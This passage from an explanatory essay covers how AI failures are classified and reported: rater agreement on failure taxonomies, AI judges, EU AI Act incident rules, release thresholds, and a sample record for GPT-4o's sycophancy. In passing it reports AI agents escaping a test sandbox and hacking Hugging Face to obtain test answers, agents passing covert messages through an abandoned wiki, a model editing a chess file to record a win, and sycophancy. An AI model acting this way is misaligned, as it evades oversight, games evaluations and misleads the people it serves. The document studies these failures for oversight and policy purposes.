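Cemri and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, their list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. This is higher than the pilot's 0.70, even though the task was harder, since the raters worked from transcripts and had 14 labels. But Cemri and colleagues measured agreement in repeated rounds while developing the list. This is a good way to write clear definitions, but people who work this way also learn how their colleagues think, whereas later users have only the written definitions.

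In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) condensed another team's taxonomy, MAST, into four categories. After guidance and practice, three annotators independently labelled 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems. Fleiss' kappa was 0.62 for the main category overall, but only 0.37 for the category of repeated actions or stalled progress. The annotators may have disagreed partly because they had to choose one main category, while the average run showed nearly three of the four symptoms.

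Discussion can hide such disagreement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it began. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the difficult cases until they agreed on every label. The discussion probably improved the labels, but the resulting agreement can't be used to judge how reliable the definitions are.

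Agreement also depends on the kind of label. For *ATBench* (2026), a test of whether AI can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the final labels about 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the harm it could cause, but only 67% for the type of failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that failures were easier to judge if they left concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicted the agent's report. An invented citation or an edited chess file leaves such evidence, but flattery often doesn't, because a rater has to know how good the user's work was to recognise it.

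### People and AI judges

Most researchers can't pay people to read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so they often use AI judges and check a sample of the results. Petrova and Burden had 50 people check Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in their study of 37 behaviours. They selected 50 conversations, of which the judge had scored 12 as clear passes, 8 as clear failures and 30 as borderline. Five people scored each conversation from 1 to 5 and ticked which of the listed good and bad behaviours they saw in it.

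The people's average scores agreed well with the judge's, with a correlation of 0.84, and were within a point of them for 84% of the conversations. The people also agreed fairly well among themselves, with an alpha of 0.73. They disagreed most about borderline conversations, where the standard deviation of their scores was 1.01, compared with 0.67 for passes and 0.33 for failures. When Petrova and Burden sorted the scores into pass, borderline and fail, the people's and the judge's scores fell in the same group for only 70% of the conversations, since a small difference can put two scores on opposite sides of a cut-off.

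The people and the judge agreed much less about the reasons for a score. Petrova and Burden compared the behaviours they ticked using F1, which is 1 if two selections are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. F1 was 0.69 for good behaviours but 0.11 for bad ones. It would be 0.11 if, for example, the judge and the majority of people each ticked nine bad behaviours and had only one in common. In the conversation about the unprofitable subscription business, one rater might object that the chatbot gave in to the user's credentials, and another that it praised the plan.

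The low figure may partly reflect vague criteria or the design of the form, as Petrova and Burden suggest, and the sample had only eight clear failures. Even so, a developer who used the judge's list of bad behaviours to decide what to repair could easily work on the wrong problem, though its scores seem good enough for comparing models.

AI judges also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, found that judges given the same inputs and definitions could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure. Domingues and colleagues use two judges from different model families, calculate how much fine-tuning changed each behaviour according to each judge, and average the results. This reduces the influence of one judge's quirks, but it doesn't help if both judges miss the same problems.

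### Why agreement doesn't make a label real

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* uses fever to illustrate how a label can be reliable without being valid. Two doctors with thermometers will agree almost perfectly about who has a fever, even if their patients have quite different diseases. Drapetomania, a diagnosis that treated running away from slavery as a disease, is a worse case. Any two physicians could have agreed on which enslaved people had run away, but their agreement would not have shown that running away was a disease.

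Agreement is still necessary. If clinicians can't agree on who has a disorder, the patients with that diagnosis are unlikely to share a cause or respond to the same treatment. But raters can agree because they share the same prejudices or were given the same definitions or the same misleading description. In the *Psychopathia Machinalis* pilot, all 12 volunteers could have chosen Inverse Reward Internalization for the boat that circled buoys, and the diagnosis still wouldn't have fitted.

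MAST's labels have a similar problem with causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to their origins and found that each common MAST label covered between 4 and 11 different ones. "Incorrect verification", for instance, included a checker that approved an invented fact and one that correctly checked the solution to the wrong task. Raters might agree every time on a label that accurately describes the symptom, but an engineer would have to repair different parts of the system depending on the origin.

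The same paper examined Who&When, a collection of failed runs with labels for the agent responsible. In 25 of the runs, the final answer came from the harness, the software around the agents, after a crash. All 25 were labeled as an agent's failure. Agreement among the raters could not have revealed the mistake, because "the harness crashed" wasn't one of the possible labels.

### A protocol for testing labels

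Anyone who proposes a list of AI failures could test it as follows.

1. **Use independent raters.** Recruit at least three people who didn't help to write the definitions. Have them work separately, and publish their agreement from before any discussion.
2. **Don't select cases that suit the list.** Take failures at random from real logs and show raters the original records. If some failures are too rare for this, include extra examples and then weight the results to match how often each failure really occurs. The DSM-5 investigators did this in Houston, where 47% of the clinic's patients qualified for the post-traumatic stress group but only 18% of the sample came from it.
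3. **Offer the whole list and "none of these".** *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) judged that 39 of 50 randomly chosen failures had no suitable label in MAST, which concentrates on coordination between agents. More than one rater should make this judgement too. When the paper instead decided by matching its own failure types to MAST's, the two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 failures, which works out to a kappa of only about 0.32.
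4. **Report each label separately.** Give the counts, raw agreement, kappa and a confidence interval for every label. Luan and colleagues' overall figure of 0.62 would suit many purposes, but somebody who wanted to count stalled runs would need to know that the figure for that label was 0.37.

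## Choosing a scheme and setting thresholds for a given use

Agreeing that a chatbot flatters its users doesn't settle whether its developer should report the flattery, delay the next release or retrain the model, and each decision needs different information. A regulator who collects incident reports needs to hear about harm quickly, often before anyone knows the cause, while an engineer can't do much without knowing the cause. A release committee needs a yes or no by a certain date. Someone comparing this year's models with last year's needs both measured the same way.

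### Reporting incidents

Under the EU's AI Act, "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it causes, even indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act doesn't define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that an incident is an unplanned deviation in performance, and that a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Read strictly, both definitions could exclude a system that did what its training rewarded. Suppose an employer's software ranks applicants by their resemblance to past employees, most of whom were men. If it reproduces that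 pattern accurately, one could argue that its performance hasn't deviated.

The draft's examples, however, include a recruitment system that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the Commission adds that readers shouldn't treat "incident" and "malfunction" as strictly distinct. A system that faithfully executes a bad specification therefore probably counts, if the harm is serious enough.

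The word "serious" also causes problems. The draft sets the minimum for property damage at 5% of the purchase price, so €4 million of damage to a €100 million factory would not qualify, but €30 of damage to a €500 laptop would.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does not require a malfunction for an event to count as an AI incident. It defines an incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to harm, and calls an event that could have led to harm an "AI hazard". Its common reporting framework has 29 criteria for describing an event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws heavily on news reports, accepts any alleged harm or near harm that involves an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of risks rather than a register, but it also uses a broad category. Its heading "malfunctions"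 includes loss of human control, even though a system that escapes control may be competently pursuing a goal it learned in training.

| Scheme | Harm it requires | Does it cover a system that did what its training rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Serious harm | Probably |
| OECD, AI incident | Actual harm | Yes |
| OECD, AI hazard | Potential harm | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Yes |
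| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "malfunctions" | None, since the heading covers risks | Yes |

The chess game harmed nobody, so it is at most a hazard in the OECD's sense. An invented citation that leads to a fine belongs in the AI Incident Database but is unlikely to count as a serious incident under EU law. The caching bug is more likely to qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the Commission would limit reports about rights to infringements that are significant and large in scale.

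In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois now have their own laws, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that they are too narrow. Its example is a breach in July 2026, when AI agents broke out of an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test.

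Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach meets all these conditions. They also object that nobody can establish whether the conditions are met without an investigation, even though the purpose of a report is to supply the information. The same objection applies to any scheme that makes people prove a malfunction before they report. People can usually see who was hurt and how, and they should be able to file a report on that basis.

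### Which EU duties apply now

Article 73 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if it involves critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but an amending law of July 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amending law's text in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Most systems on the market before those dates will be covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Article 73 therefore seems to apply formally but to have little practical effect before December 2027.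 According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had still not published its final guidance in summer 2026.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI has also signed a voluntary code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

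TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a case that fits these rules badly. For two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used an abandoned German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applied, but OpenAI called the behavior misalignment and reported it to the Commission.

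Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the code of practice also covers "near misses", a term that doesn't appear in the Act. Companies that sign the code have to reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that a risk is no longer acceptable. They therefore have a low threshold for tracking events and a high one for notifying the authorities, which seems right for cases like the wiki and the chess game.

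Unreleased models are another gap. TNW notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, but that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was for internal research. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) still considers that breach reportable, but warns that future ones may not be. In addition to relying on reports, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

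### Deciding whether to release a model

Suppose a developer tests a new model shortly before its planned release and finds that it deceives people and goes beyond its authorised tasks more often than the previous version did.

These findings are matters of degree, and the previous version also deceived people in some tests. The developer therefore needs a cut-off for how much deception is too much, because it must either release the model on the planned date or hold it back. If it adds an intermediate option, such as releasing the model only to selected customers, it needs two cut-offs.

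Whether the deception is a malfunction matters less for deciding whether to hold the model back than for repairing it. If the developer found that the training reward had favoured deceptive answers, the model would have correctly followed a bad specification. Users would still receive the same deceptive answers, so the case for holding the model back would be just as strong.

### What a cut-off costs

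Turning a score into a yes or no throws information away. Suppose that models' flattery scores follow a bell curve and correlate with how often users regret taking a model's advice. If researchers replace the scores with the labels "flattering" and "not flattering", the correlation shrinks:

new correlation = old correlation × height of the bell curve at the cut ÷ √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of models above the cut, and the height is that of a standard bell curve at the cut. With the cut at the median, the height is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the correlation falls to about 80% of its original size. If only the top tenth of models count as flattering, it falls to about 58.5%. A correlation of 0.50 would become 0.40 in the first case and 0.29 in the second. To detect the weaker correlation equally well, researchers would need roughly 1.6 times as many models in the first case and 2.9 times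 as many in the second.

Replacing flattery scores with labels loses information, because a model just above the threshold gets the same label as the model with the highest score, while a nearly identical model just below the threshold gets a different one. People who keep the original scores can apply a threshold when a decision requires one and still use the full scale for research.

Chance is also most likely to change the result when a model's true rate is near the threshold. Suppose a developer allows flattery in up to 5% of test conversations, and a model's true rate is 6%. The model would pass a test of 400 conversations about 23% of the time, but a test of 4,000 less than 1% of the time. A developer who expects a close result should plan to test more conversations.

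### Where to put the cut-off

The best place for a cut-off depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. A false alarm holds back a sound model, and a miss releases a faulty one. If p is now the probability that a model has a serious failure, the expected costs are:

holding it back: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

releasing it: p × cost of a miss

Holding the model back is cheaper when:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

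If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a failure is a probability of 1/20, or 5%. If both do equal harm, it is 50%. The penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers in tests follows from the same arithmetic.

A low threshold leads to many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of candidate models have the failure, and that a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the sound ones. The probability that a flagged model really has the failure is:

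0.02 × 0.9 ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

This is above 5%, so a committee with these costs should hold back every flagged model, even though more than four in five are sound. Doing so minimises the expected cost, though it may seem too cautious to colleagues who look only at the number of false alarms.

The result depends on whose losses the formula counts. A developer bears most of the loss from a delay, while the public bears much of the loss from a harmful release. If the developer counts only 4 of the 19 units of harm, its threshold rises to 1/5, or 20%, and it releases the flagged model. This is the strongest reason for letting someone outside the company set or at least review the threshold. For rare catastrophes, though, nobody knows the losses or the probabilities well, so a committee that enters precise numbers may only be disguising a guess.

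The right threshold depends on the use. A false entry in an internal log wastes a few minutes, so engineers should log a suspected failure even if it is probably nothing. Recalling a product that millions of people depend on requires much better evidence.

### Gaming the threshold

A fixed cut-off gives people a reason to end up on the right side of it. The simplest way is to repeat a test until the model passes. The model with a true flattery rate of 6% has a 23% chance of passing a 400-conversation test once, but its chance of passing at least one of four such tests is:

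1 − 0.77⁴ ≈ 65%

Developers can make a model appear to meet a limit by repeating a test and reporting only the best results. They can prevent this by fixing the number of tests in advance and reporting every result. A developer can also train a model on material so similar to the test that it passes without improving elsewhere. If many models score just below a limit and hardly any score just above it, outsiders have reason to be suspicious, and they can check with test conversations that the developer has never seen.

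Companies can also dispute what a threshold means. A provider that wants to avoid reporting an incident has an incentive to interpret "serious" narrowly, particularly if reporting looks like a confession. In a passage Hennis quotes, the EU's code of practice tries to weaken this incentive by stating that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That may reassure companies that worry about blame, but it doesn't help with incidents they fail to notice. According to TNW, outside researchers, not OpenAI or the regulators, discovered the activity on the German wiki.

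### Finding and repairing a cause

An engineer repairing a failure needs to reproduce it, find its cause and check that the repair works, so classifying failures by mechanism is most useful to them. They can mostly ignore legal definitions and cut-offs.

Ko shows why the check should cover a whole episode. In the simulation of a robot that fails to brake for a person, switching off the faulty suppressor for a single step makes the robot brake hard at that step. An engineer who looked only at that step would think the problem was solved, but the robot still gets too close to the person, 0.1 seconds later than before. Ko also wants investigators to change an internal signal only to values that real sensor data could produce, because otherwise the robot may stop for a reason that could never arise in practice.

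The same precautions would apply to the chess game. If developers stop a model from editing the file that stores the position, they should then let it play complete games and see whether it finds another way to record a win, such as replacing the opposing engine with a weaker one. If it does, they have blocked one method without changing whatever makes the model look for such methods.

Repairing a system can make it harder to find out why it failed. Under Article 73, providers must tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause. The Commission's draft gives overwriting training data and modifying log files as examples. Even where Article 73 doesn't apply, a developer that withdraws a model in a hurry, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, would be wise to keep the old weights, system prompt and logs.

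### Psychiatry's hybrids

Diagnosing personality disorders involves both a yes-or-no decision and a judgment of degree. The previous edition of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases listed separate personality disorders, and people with severe problems often qualified for several. The current edition, ICD-11, has a single diagnosis of personality disorder. The clinician first decides whether the patient has it, then rates it as mild, moderate or severe based on problems with sense of self and relationships, distress, and the risk of harm to the patient or others.

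Next, the clinician can add any of five trait descriptors:

- negative affectivity, a tendency to strong unpleasant emotions
- detachment from other people
- dissociality, or disregard for others' rights and feelings
- disinhibition, or acting on impulse
- anankastia, a rigid perfectionism.

The traits are dimensions, but clinicians record each one only as present or absent, which loses information, as any cut-off does. The code "personality difficulty" covers milder problems that are worth noting but fall below the threshold for a disorder.

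The World Health Organization made one exception to this scheme by keeping a descriptor for a "borderline pattern", which closely resembles the old category of borderline personality disorder. Experts disagreed about whether it was a distinct condition or a sign of general severity. But some patients had gained access to treatment through that diagnosis, and there were concerns that they would lose that access. A category can be worth keeping for practical reasons even when the evidence for a natural boundary is poor.

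DSM-5 includes an alternative model for personality disorders alongside the traditional categories. Clinicians rate impairment from 0 to 4 and describe the patient's traits in five domains. These domains are much like those of ICD-11, except that psychoticism (odd beliefs and experiences) replaces anankastia. The model also keeps six named disorders, each combining impairment with particular traits. The World Health Organization considered using the model but judged it too complicated for most clinics worldwide.

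### A sample record for the GPT-4o update

An AI failure record could combine the two forms in a similar way, with a plain, searchable category and separate fields for the details. Jeong's *M-CARE* reports already mix groups with axes. The illustrative record below uses three severity grades: 1 for flattery that affects only the tone of an answer, 2 for flattery that makes the advice worse, and 3 for flattery that encourages risky acts.

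| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type and unit | Sycophancy, in the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used in late April 2025 |
| Specification breached | The Model Spec, which discourages flattery. The model probably didn't breach its training objective |
| Mechanism | Suspected: a new reward based on users' ratings weakened the main reward. Evidence: OpenAI's explanation |
| Severity | 3, because the model urged impulsive actions |
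| Persistence | Recurred across conversations until OpenAI returned to an earlier version |
| Harm | Possible harm to users who followed bad advice, and to people around them. Number unknown |

The severity field describes the model's behaviour, while the harm field describes what happened to people. The two can differ widely, because a grade 3 answer harms nobody if the user ignores it, and a grade 1 answer might do damage if it persuades someone to submit a poor job application. A release committee would look mainly at severity and persistence, because it has to decide before the public has used the model. A regulator would start with harm. If OpenAI published evidence that something other than the ratings had caused the flattery, an editor could change only the mechanism field.

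The most serious objection to such a record is its complexity. Raters can disagree about every field. If two raters agree 90% of the time on each of the six fields, and their disagreements are independent, they agree on the whole record only 53% of the time:

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

Long forms also discourage people from reporting. One answer is to ask the first reporter only what happened and who was affected, and have a specialist complete the other fields later. Article 73 similarly lets a provider send an incomplete report first and a full one afterwards. A small company that only wants to count invented citations doesn't need the full record, and a clearly defined category is enough.

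### Comparing models over time

Someone who wants to know whether models flatter less than they did two years ago needs comparable scores from both years. Pass rates can be misleading. If a developer lowers its limit for flattery from 5% to 3% of conversations, more models will fail even if none has changed.

Medical statisticians have to separate the effects of a new classification from real changes in disease. When the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, statisticians coded the same death certificates under both. The new rules increased the number of deaths attributed to Alzheimer's disease by about 55%. Without that comparison, people might have mistaken the increase for a real rise in deaths from the disease.

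AI researchers can do the same more easily, because they can store transcripts and label them again. When they revise a definition or replace an AI judge, they should score a sample of old transcripts with both versions and publish the difference. New tests can also reuse some tasks from old ones, so that models from different years answer some of the same questions. These shared tasks need to be kept out of training data, since a model that has seen them in training will appear to have improved.

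The same label can mean different levels of severity on different scales. A "moderate" impairment in DSM-5's alternative model corresponds roughly to a "mild" personality disorder in ICD-11. Two registers of AI failures could differ in the same way over "severe", so each record should name the edition of the scale used for its rating.

Some revisions to a scheme make it impossible to convert old figures by formula. If a register once had a single heading for "false statements" and now has separate ones for invented citations and outdated facts, someone has to recount from the original transcripts to divide the old total correctly.
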